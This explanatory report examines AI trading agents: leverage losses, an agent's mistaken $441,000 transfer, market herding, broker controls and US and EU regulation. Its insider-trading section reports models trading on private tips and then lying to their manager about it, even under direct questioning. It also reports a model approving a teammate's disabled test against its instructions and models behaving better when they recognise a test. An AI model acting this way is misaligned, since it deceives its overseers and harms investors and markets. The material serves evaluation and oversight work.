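The agents took slightly larger positions in the most volatile coins than in the least volatile ones. The least volatile coins had an hourly volatility of about 0.31%, or roughly 1.5% a day (0.31% × √24), so with five times leverage, an ordinary day's move changed the collateral by about 7.5%. The most volatile coins had an hourly volatility of 1.75%, or 8.6% a day, which meant a 43% change at the same leverage. To keep the risk equal, the agents would have needed leverage below one on the most volatile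 coins, which means not borrowing at all.

The median position lost 0.11% in the calmest group and 0.98% in the wildest. The share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% to 4.3%, although most of that increase had appeared by the third group.

Users had largely set this leverage themselves. Each step up on the risk slider raised it by about 0.4, and when the written strategy named a figure, agents followed it closely. An agent that uses the leverage its owner asked for is reliable in that respect, but it isn't safe if neither the agent nor the harness reduces that leverage when the market becomes dangerous.

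Liquidations were rare but made up 74% of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations in the sample, 128 came from agents that followed a momentum strategy (buying what has been rising) and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents accounted for about 11% of positions, and about 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of the rest. None of the 411 positions from momentum agents with lower frequency settings were liquidated.

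Seventy different agents contributed to this pattern, but it doesn't prove that the frequency slider caused the losses. Written instructions often overrode the slider in the second fleet, so users who chose the maximum setting may mainly have been those who wanted aggressive trading in every respect. DXRG could test this by assigning the setting at random. The combination is a useful warning sign, but turning down one slider may not remove the danger.

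### The effect of the screen

The prompt listed the three coins that had gained the most, the three that had lost the most and the three most heavily traded. These coins accounted for 46.5% of the agents' new positions. If the agents had picked at random from everything available, the figure would have been 8.9%.

That gap could exist because agents tend to choose fast-moving coins. To isolate the effect of the list, Barton and colleagues compared the coins with the third- and fourth-largest gains, which are nearly identical on average except that only the third appears on the list. Agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked coins and 160 in fourth-ranked ones. After adjustment, being listed made a coin about 1.75 times as likely to be chosen, with a margin of error from 1.49 to 2.06.

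A developer who lengthens the list from three gainers to five will therefore change what the agents buy, even if the model and strategy stay the same. The extra attention wasn't profitable, either. On average, the coins that agents bet on had already moved 1.4% in the direction of the bet over the previous four hours, and they showed no clear further move in that direction over the next four.

### Asking the agent to calculate its own danger

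DXRG tried to reduce liquidations by telling agents in the prompt to work out and state how far the price could move against them before the exchange closed the position. In Claude's bitcoin trade, for example, that distance was less than 4%. An agent that had just written down such a small number might borrow less.

Agents stated the distance in only 45% of the cases where they opened a position, and doing so made no difference to the size of their positions. Agents that stated it had 5.8% of their positions liquidated, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't. The calculation itself probably did no harm, as Barton and colleagues think agents tended to include it when they were about to trade aggressively. But stating the distance clearly failed as a safeguard, since an agent can describe a risk correctly and still take it.

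An automatic exit rule would have worked better than the agents' own decisions about when to close positions. Barton and colleagues recalculated the recorded positions as if code had closed each one after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result improved by 39 basis points per position (margin of error: 21 to 57), and about 60% of the improvement came from preventing liquidations. The researchers tried 16 exit rules, so the best results partly reflect luck, but 11 of the 16 clearly beat the agents' decisions. None of the rules made the fleet profitable, as we would expect from rules that limit losses without improving the choice of coins.

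There is also little sign that a stronger model would have helped. In June 2026, DXRG replayed 416 recorded situations with three newer models, including Claude Fable 5, and measured how far each fell short of the best result available in hindsight. The average shortfalls were between 2.63% and 2.64%, too close to separate the models. Claude was more consistent. When Barton and colleagues required a trade and repeated each situation three times, Claude changed its choice in 35% of situations, compared with 90% to 95% for the two Qwen models. It also cost $203.61 to run, compared with $8.25 for Qwen3.7 Plus. However, the situations came from only seven days, and a replay can't show how the models would have managed an account over several months.

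### What individual owners report

People who build their own agents have had mixed results. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, spent two and a half weeks teaching a Claude agent his approach to trading and gave it $100,000 of simulated money. The agent gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500, but at times it was down as much as 22% from a peak.

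The agent kept choosing large, stable companies, and Nesler repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. Its return therefore reflects his appetite for risk as well as the model's choices. He also gave it about $30 of real money to bet on Kalshi, a prediction market. It won about 60% of its bets on the price of bitcoin but lost all the money. Nesler has published his code but doesn't recommend using it with real money.

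Success stories on social media are much less reliable. One post on X, viewed 4.7 million times, claimed that an agent had made 5,860% in two days on another prediction market. Another account, run by an AI agent, later showed that the claim was impossible. Some similar posts led readers to malware. Even honest posts give a distorted picture, because people are more likely to publicize gains than losses.

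### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency worth about $441,000 on paper when it meant to send about $300. The agent had lost track of what it already owned. Its owner, Nik Pash, found no sign of an attack, according to *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash.

Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, access to trading tools and an account on X. Strangers then created a coin named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million coins. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this coin and sending it to people who asked for money.

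The failure happened in several steps:

1. The agent produced a tool name longer than the 200 characters its model provider allowed. The provider rejected every later request in that session, so the agent stopped working.
2. Pash started a new session. The agent kept its saved files but lost its working memory, including the fact that it owned 52 million coins. It had never written this down.
3. At Pash's request, the agent read its old conversations. It picked up the habit of sending coins to strangers but not the contents of its wallet.
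4. Someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of coins and checked its balance only afterwards.
5. It saw 52 million coins, took them all for the new purchase, and sent everything.

The public transaction record confirms the transfer, but Pash is the only source for the explanation. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* notes that some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention raised the coin's price. The paper value also overstates the loss. The recipient sold the coins within about 15 minutes but received only around $40,000 because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price.

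A restart test could have revealed the fault. The tester puts coins the agent didn't buy into its wallet, ends the session without warning, starts a new one, and asks for a small gift. The agent fails if it sends more than it has just bought. Testing the agent's judgement in normal conditions would probably have missed the fault, since it had made many such gifts without trouble. The remedy is to compare the balances before and after the purchase, as AStockArena does.

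Without that test, the agent could still have made the same mistake about its balance, but a limit of $500 per transfer in the wallet's code would have blocked the payment. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a system that checks an agent's recorded payments against a maximum amount and a list of approved recipients, and compensates the user if the agent broke either rule. Such a check could have flagged this transfer without anyone having to work out what the agent intended. A maximum amount would have suited this agent better than a list of recipients, because it gave money to strangers.

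## Do agents keep to the law when breaking it would pay, and are they safe in numbers?

A payment limit would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but it can't block an illegal trade of ordinary size. Suppose an agent learns from a private message that two companies are about to merge, and buys a few shares in one of them before the announcement. This would be insider trading, which means trading on important information that the public doesn't have. Yet the trade could pass every test described so far, because it is small, it is based on correct facts, and its profit comes from choosing the right stock. Evaluators therefore have to test separately whether an agent follows the rules, by giving it a chance to profit from breaking one.

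### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a chance to profit from insider trading in a simulation. GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform. It received an insider tip and later had to report to its manager. The researchers indicated in the prompt that the firm disapproved of insider trading, and they never told GPT-4 to lie. GPT-4 still traded on the tip, and according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), it consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

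Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, notes that GPT-4's likelihood of trading on the tip changed substantially as its instructions went from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. The agent saw a public recommendation to hold a stock and private news of an imminent merger. After it decided whether to trade and reported its reasons, its manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. The researchers used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs. They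 also tested teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and a third made the trade.

| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded and misreported why | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Traded, misreported why and kept up the deception when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Most agents acting alone did not use the tip, but nearly all of those that did also hid that they had used it, so asking an agent whether it broke a rule is a very poor check. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B planned in its private reasoning to deny any prior knowledge, then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted a promising stock. An auditor could catch this by checking what the agent read before it traded, and by repeating the decision without the tip to see whether the agent still buys.

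Ethical instructions worked much better on single agents than on teams. With these instructions and the firm's survival at stake, about 9% of single agents traded on the tip and deceived the manager to the end, compared with 80% of teams. But the first agent's role in each team included passing on private market signals, so the division of labor may explain part of the difference.

Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty that did not involve trading. A smaller model with the same honesty training also corrected each model's answers word by word. Sustained deception fell from 31% to 6% for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. This is a large improvement, but 15% is still far more than a broker would accept from an employee.

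### Did the models intend to deceive?

Shkolnikov argues that these experiments don't show that a model formed its own plan to deceive, because the prompt supplied the role, the goal and the temptation. Concealment can also happen by chance. A program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip, and another to decide whether to admit it, will trade on the tip and hide that it did a quarter of the time, without aiming to mislead anyone.

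Shkolnikov's test for more deliberate deception compares two false statements. Denying an illegal trade that took place protects the gain, while admitting to one that never happened gains nothing. If a model favors the false denial much more than the false admission, the benefit of misleading the manager is probably influencing its answer.

The trade and the false report are a problem for the trading agent's owner whatever caused them. The cause matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. If the role in the prompt caused the behavior, a developer may be able to prevent much of it by changing the role, but another user could bring it back with a more aggressive prompt.

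### Newer models make their own exceptions

The models in the 2026 rerun are well behind current frontier models. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which tests whether agents resist a teammate who pushes them to cut corners and whether they report misconduct. Frontier models passed at least 93% of these tests, while open-weight models resisted the pressure in 75% of cases.

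The remaining failures usually happened because a model decided that breaking a rule was harmless. In one coding task, a teammate switched off a faulty test and asked for approval. Claude Opus approved the change three times, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. When switching off a check could have hurt someone, it refused every time. Those refusals are reassuring about serious harm, but many financial rules protect people the agent never sees. An agent might judge it harmless to make a small trade while its owner is barred from trading, but the trade would still break the rule.

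These were not trading tasks, and many conduct tests cover a different problem from the one a trading firm faces. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), for example, tests whether an agent will turn against its company. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that evaluators have given less attention to cases where the company's interests conflict with the law, such as insider trading, where the illegal trade makes money for the firm. A model that is loyal to its company could do well on tests of loyalty and badly on tests where breaking the law benefits the company.

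A test also has to put agents under pressure. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), language models ran competing coffee businesses, and when their only instruction was to maximize net income, none of them messaged its rival. The researchers then added pressure by setting a $20,000 revenue target, higher than any model had reached, and telling the agents they would be replaced if they missed it. A trading firm could similarly set a return target that agents cannot reach legally.

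### Does a staged test predict real behavior?

A model may recognize that it is in a test and behave better than it would in use. The insider-trading experiment is especially exposed to this, because newer models may have read about it in training, just as they may have read about the 2020 crash. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 10% of the cases it takes to be real, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate would be

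0.2 × 10% = 2%

and the true rate would be five times as high. The error can also run the other way. A model that treats the scenario as fiction may play a crooked trader, in which case the test exaggerates the danger.

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognize by building it from a real agent's records. They take a stored prompt, add a private tip about a merger, formatted like the agent's usual messages, and replay the decision without sending any orders. In a second version, the merger news is public. An agent that follows the law should often buy on the public news but never on the private tip. An agent that buys in neither case may be inactive rather than law-abiding. Evaluators can also repeat the test while varying how realistic the scenario looks. If violations become more common as it becomes more realistic, the rate measured in the laboratory is probably lower than the rate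 in real trading.

Even a convincing test can miss rare violations. After 300 runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet of 3,505 agents, the size of DXRG's first, would commit about 35 violations if every agent had one such chance to break the law.

### How learning programs came to trade like a cartel

Traders can also cause harm together when none of them would fail a test alone. A cartel is a group of competitors that hold back in order to share higher profits. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, showed that simple learning programs can reach a similar result without communicating. They adapted a standard economic model of a market and simulated it in repeated rounds:

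1. Two programs learn the true value of an asset, and each chooses one of 15 order sizes.
2. Other traders, who don't know the value, place random orders.
3. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Large orders from the two programs push the price towards the true value, which reduces their profit per unit.
4. Each program records its profit and updates its score for the order size it chose.

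The programs use a method called Q-learning, which updates scores as follows:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score available next round)

Here α, set at 0.01, controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profits. The program scores each order separately for each situation, defined by the current value and the previous round's value and price. It usually picks the order with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, less often over time.

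If both programs trade less, both can earn more. In a similar market that Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, solved exactly, two traders who place orders a quarter smaller than the competitive size each earn an eighth more. Dou and colleagues measured how close the programs came to this:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

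The average index was above 0, the competitive level, at every amount of random trading they tested. The programs reached these above-competitive values in two different ways.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the information in prices, the programs learned to punish each other for trading too aggressively. If an unusual price suggested that one of them had done so, both traded aggressively for a while, which cut their profits. The threat of this punishment kept them restrained the rest of the time.

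In other conditions, the programs held back from bold orders because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a bold order has a score of 10 and a cautious order has a score of 8, and ignore future profits. One unlucky loss of 200 lowers the bold order's score to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9. The program then prefers the cautious order and rarely tries the bold one again, so the bold order's score stays too low. A lucky gain of 200 would raise the score to 11.9, but the program would keep choosing the bold order until ordinary results brought the score back down. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, and because the results of bold orders vary more, both programs end up trading too cautiously.

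In both cases, prices became less accurate and other traders paid for the programs' extra profit. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs had no agreement and no intent. The objection is strongest for the learning flaw, where neither program responds to the other. A better learning method would fix that flaw, while programs that punish each other are a problem for competition policy.

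### Do language-model agents collude?

The Q-learning programs needed at least 20 million rounds to settle on a strategy, and language-model agents don't learn this way when they trade. Tran and Yu therefore tested language models directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for one round, and compared its rival's next moves in the copy and the original. In a real cartel, the rival would punish the change and make it unprofitable.

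None of the language-model traders punished unless Tran and Yu told them to. The traders, which included GPT-5.5 and seven open-weight models, earned profits at or below the competitive level, so they had no cartel to protect. The test did detect punishment by agents instructed to punish, so it would probably have detected strong punishment by the others.

Judging the agents only by their results would have been misleading. On a scale based on how aggressively the agents traded, where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a market with little random trading and 1.37 in one with a lot, but it had barely adjusted its orders to the market. A smaller Qwen model, which Tran and Yu trained by having it trade against itself, earned as much as a cartel would in one market, but only because it had learned to order exactly the number shown in its prompt.

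Language models came closer to collusion when they set prices for goods. GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, whereas a firm interested only in its current profit would have matched about a third of it. But the model reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions. Tran and Yu also trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it. In 4 of 9 training runs, copies of the resulting model kept prices high when they competed with each other and made a 10% cut unprofitable. Training can therefore produce this behavior unintentionally.

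*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that language-model sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another and when an authority figure pressed them for profit, and less under regulatory oversight. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) disputes this kind of evidence. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because language models may fail to reach competitive prices even when they aren't colluding. But that study covered only two simple markets and few frontier models, so its results don't rule out collusion among stronger agents that can negotiate.

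### Agents that read one another's posts

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) studied how communication affects trading agents. Its 200 agents each had $100,000 in simulated money to trade US stocks at live prices for seven days. They were divided into groups of ten, and each group ran on one model: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each model, one group worked in isolation, three used message boards, and one read its members' published notes.

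Communication often made portfolios more alike. Excluding a fund that tracks the S&P 500, pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents held an average of 14% of their money in the same stocks, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups that communicated. For Grok, the overlap was 8% in isolation and 20% to 44% on the boards. Claude showed no consistent pattern, and GPT held almost nothing but the index fund by the end.

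Agents that communicated also sold together more often. The table shows the share of sales that came within 30 minutes of a groupmate's sale of the same stock.

| Model | Isolated group | Four communicating groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31% | 40–75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 62–71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60–83% |

Some of this difference is automatic, because agents that own the same stocks have more chances to sell them together. Each combination of model and channel also had only one group, so an early coincidence could have shaped a whole group's results.

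A better test of influence used the order in which the agents started each morning. The order changed daily, so chance determined whether an agent saw a groupmate's latest post before it acted. Seeing the post made the agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of eight or more words from it (95% interval 1.7 to 11.8). The estimated increase in the chance of making the same trade that morning was 2.4 points, but the interval, −4.1 to 9.3, includes zero. An evaluator therefore can't assume that agents who copy each other's language also copy each other's trades.

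Trading rules seemed to spread more slowly. On 2 October, a Claude agent posted a rule for when to cut its holdings of chip stocks. Five groupmates repeated it within 80 minutes, and all ten had adopted it before the market opened on 5 October.

False information also spread among the agents. One DeepSeek agent mistook a report about a March attack for news of a new one, and a second agent repeated the claim within three minutes. Another agent published a correction five minutes later. The first agent received the correction the next day, but its notes still described a new attack when the study ended.

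### The same trade without a word

Agents can also make the same trade without communicating. All 50 Claude agents, including the ten in isolation, bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. The rush into FEET in DXRG's first fleet was similar.

Using different models may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. It removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were across models. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. The evidence for this trend is limited because the study tested only seven models, none of them at the current frontier.

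Adding more agents doesn't cancel out the errors they share. In Ross and colleagues' data, combining any number of these models would average out errors at most about as well as combining two independent ones.

Acting alike can be useful when the shared information is right. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. The researchers then showed all the agents commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The test was severe because the commentary told agents to use the lower value, but a single agent's results would not have revealed the difference between the two markets.

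### Can different settings keep agents apart?

Li and colleagues found marked differences in trading behavior between models, agent designs and sources of information. In Wang's experiment, a single sentence in the prompt, the 30% cash rule, changed how much stock an agent held. If thousands of owners choose different rules, their agents may not all trade in the same way.

Communication can help agents spread out their trades. In the Grok group with shared notes, at least five agents avoided stocks they considered crowded, and the group's overlap stayed close to that of the isolated group. Some Claude agents staggered their selling prices so they wouldn't all sell at once.

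But giving agents different settings is useful only if it makes them respond differently to the same event. Suppose one agent keeps 20% of its account in stocks and another keeps 80%, and both sell half of their shares after the same headline. Both orders push the price down. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models varied less in their strategies than human traders did. Variety can cause problems too. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that markets with a mix of language models could swing widely without any outside shock.

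### What a market-level test has to measure

An evaluator first needs to know how similar the agents' trades are, especially their sales after bad news. To find the cause, Fayaz and colleagues recommend a comparison with isolated agents:

excess overlap = overlap with communication − overlap in isolation

If agents' trades overlap much more when they can communicate than when they are isolated, restricting communication may help. If the trades of isolated agents already overlap, the cause is more likely to be the model, the prompt or the news. The total overlap matters in both cases, because a wave of selling moves the price whatever caused it.

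The test also has to compare the agents' combined orders with what the market can absorb. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for agentic trading by September 2026. If each sold $1,000 of the same small company's stock, the orders would total more than $150 million. Simulated accounts can show that agents would sell together, but not how the market would respond, because simulated orders don't move the price.

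To test whether agents are safe in numbers, an evaluator needs a simulated market in which orders move prices. In Wang and Saxena's version, one false headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because they all sold everything within one decision cycle. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with a false headline. Even without a false headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the size of the simulated market, so a tester should add agents step by step until the market fails. The tester can then use Tran and Yu's forced changes to check whether the agents also punish competition.

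Real markets need monitoring too, because owners keep changing their agents. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) predicts, for example, that institutions using AI hold more similar portfolios than other institutions do, and that their returns move together more closely in a crisis than in calm periods. Investigators could check these predictions, but they would need holdings and returns from many institutions, which the owner of a single agent doesn't have.

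## Who answers for a trading agent, and what must be checked before it trades?

In 2026, several US brokers began to let retail customers hand their accounts to AI agents. The brokers' terms make the customer responsible for the results, and US regulators haven't settled how much responsibility remains with the broker or with the company behind the model. The broker can see whether thousands of agents whose orders it handles are selling the same stock, which the owner of a single agent can't see.

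### What the brokers offer

Public launched its agents on 31 March, followed by Robinhood on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. Webull has a similar service.

At Robinhood, a customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI programs use outside services. Robinhood gives the agent a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money the customer puts there (Robinhood, 2026). The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At first, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held, but Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency. In September it also launched agents that customers set up inside its own app (Asianet Newsable, *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*).

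Finder compared the published terms of all five brokers.

| Broker | Main controls | What the terms make the customer responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account, notice of each trade, disconnection | All risk from the agent's trades |
| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts | Judging whether the strategy is suitable and checking the instructions |
| SoFi (Composer) | Customer sets the rules in advance and can backtest them | The final decision on every trade |
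| Coinbase | Separate sub-account, limits on capital, assets and trade size | All trading activity |
| Webull | No separate account described | Checking orders and watching positions |

Coinbase also offers Coinbase Advisor, which is registered as an investment adviser with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. That makes it a fiduciary, so it must act in the customer's interest. It also needs the customer's approval before it acts. Its terms still make customers fully responsible for their trading.

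Some larger firms keep out third-party agents. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports that Schwab blocks agents that log in with a customer's password, because they operate inside its systems without its controls. Schwab plans an official connection that would let agents read balances and research but not move money. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers who give agents access to their bank accounts that "there's a liability transfer".

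### Limits on losses and reports of losses

A customer who puts $2,000 in a separate account can lose at most that amount if the agent can only buy shares outright. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms under which its employees tested the in-app agents before launch, warns that an agent with a margin (borrowing) account can lose more than the customer put in. The customer can also lose more than the deposit if the agent can reach money outside the account. The Defiant reports that customers of Coinbase's service could choose at launch between an isolated account and one that drew on their main balance.

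Notifications and activity feeds can't stop a trade because they report it only afterward. Under the employee agreement, an agent could run an automated task as often as once a minute, so a tester who checked the app after an hour might find 60 rounds of trading. Disconnecting the agent prevents further orders, but the customer has to notice the problem first. In the employee version, switching the agent off also didn't cancel orders that Robinhood had already received.

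Approving each trade limits losses if the customer reads the requests carefully. In Alpha Arena's second round, Qwen made about a hundred trades a day. At that rate, a customer would have to approve a trade every four minutes throughout a US trading day, and many would soon approve without reading or turn approvals off. Finder notes that approvals are on by default for Robinhood's in-app agents. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that a connected agent's trades can go through without confirmation if the customer has told the agent not to ask.

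None of these protections ensures that the agent makes good decisions. An agent could misread a headline and put the whole $2,000 in one company while staying within its account, and the notification would still be accurate. SoFi's backtests come closest to checking the strategy, but good results may reflect luck or a rising market. A separate account doesn't protect information either. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including the ones it can't trade in.

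The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage firm fails. It does not cover the loss when an agent buys a stock that falls, though customers may also assume it does.

### The rules for conventional algorithms

The main US rule on automated orders is SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC adopted it in 2010, when some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name with no checks on the way. A broker with access to an exchange now has to run its own checks on customers' orders as well as on its own. It must

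- block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
- block trades that the customer or broker isn't allowed to make, and let only approved people and accounts use the system;
- send reports of completed trades to its surveillance staff immediately;
- review the controls at least once a year, with a yearly certification by its chief executive.

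The broker chooses the limits. If it sets a customer's limit at the value of the account, an order to spend the entire account on one stock will pass. The rule protects the market and the broker from orders the customer can't pay for, but does much less to protect customers from their own agents. It also covers only securities, so it doesn't apply to an agent that trades bitcoin.

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since 2018. It requires firms to test new or substantially changed algorithms away from the live market before using them. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working under stressed conditions. A person chosen by senior management then authorizes the release, and the algorithm starts with limits on what and how much it can trade.

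Once the algorithm is running, the firm needs caps on the price, value and volume of its orders. It also needs a throttle that stops a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until staff restart it. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds. A kill switch must be able to cancel every unfilled order at once. Each year the firm reviews its systems and tests them with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

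RTS 6 does not require an algorithm's trades to be profitable or well reasoned, so a strategy that loses a little money every day can pass.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US stocks until 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains how the loss happened.

1. Knight had updated its order-routing program so that it could take part in a new service on the New York Stock Exchange. The update reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers.
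2. A technician copied the update to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.
3. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares years earlier without retesting the function, so the server kept sending new orders after it had filled the customers' original ones.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the update from the other seven servers. That started Power Peg on those servers as well.

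Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of short positions.

A second person checking the eighth server could have prevented this, but a pre-trade limit would have contained the loss even if nobody had found the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted positions built up, but no code enforced it, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that size. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the market access rule.

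### Which checks fit a language-model agent?

Order limits work unchanged for a language-model agent because they don't depend on how the agent reached its decision. Repetition throttles also suit these agents. They could stop one that keeps selling because of a false reading of its holdings, as happened in TradeTrap.

Alerts and kill switches are harder to apply to retail accounts. A trading firm has people at their desks who can respond to a five-second alert, while the owner of a retail agent may be asleep. Code would have to handle some of the response, for example by cancelling open orders and pausing the agent when its record of holdings no longer matches the broker's.

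Testing before release needs the biggest change, because a language model can pass a test case once and fail it the next time. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions once in every 200 decisions. At 20 decisions a day, that is about one error every ten days. If errors are independent and the test situations resemble real ones, a test of 20 situations, each run once, would miss the fault 90% of the time (0.995²⁰). Running each situation 30 times would reduce that to 5% (0.995⁶⁰⁰). Tests therefore need to repeat each situation many times and pass an agent only if its error rate is acceptable.

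RTS 6 requires new tests before a substantial update, which assumes that the firm knows about the update. The agent that Robinhood's employees tested ran on a model from Anthropic, and the agreement allowed Robinhood to switch to another provider after notifying them. With a connected agent, the customer chooses the model and the model's vendor can replace it, and the broker may not find out about either the choice or the replacement. Customers can also rewrite the prompt at any time, and a single sentence, such as Wang's cash rule, can be a substantial change.

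No manager could approve every such edit, but software could rerun the tests. It would record the model version and prompt behind each order and keep a fixed set of past situations. Whenever the model, prompt or tools changed, it would replay those situations several times and compare the orders with earlier ones. If they differed greatly, it would pause the agent until its owner had reviewed the difference. This would be more useful than an annual review, since an agent may run on several models between reviews.

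### What US regulators have said

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms under the SEC, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. It published a longer discussion in January. According to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), FINRA warned that agents might act beyond their authority, that their multi-step reasoning might be hard to reconstruct, and that general-purpose models might lack financial expertise. It also warned that a badly designed objective could lead an agent to act against investors' interests.

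FINRA did not add any requirements. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* explains that its rules are technology-neutral, meaning they apply equally whatever technology a firm uses. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, repeated in October 2026 that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI".

Those obligations include testing. Cahill Gordon's *AI Compliance Considerations* (2025) cites a 2015 notice in which FINRA called testing before use an essential part of a firm's procedures for algorithmic trading. FINRA also told firms to test their code under various market conditions and document the results. FINRA's rules apply when member firms use AI, but it is less clear what they require when a customer brings an agent to the firm.

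In 2023, the SEC proposed rules that would have required brokers and advisers to deal with conflicts of interest in programs that predict or steer investors' behavior. In-app agents raise this conflict because a broker that earns money from each trade benefits when its customers' agents trade often. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Even if adopted, the rules would not have addressed whether a program acts on correct facts.

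SEC chairman Paul Atkins set out the agency's current approach in May 2026. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and he rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime.

On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent Atkins 13 questions about agents in retail accounts. They asked whether the SEC had required any limits on funding, positions or order sizes, and whether it had assessed the risk that agents would act on false information or all make the same trades. They also asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

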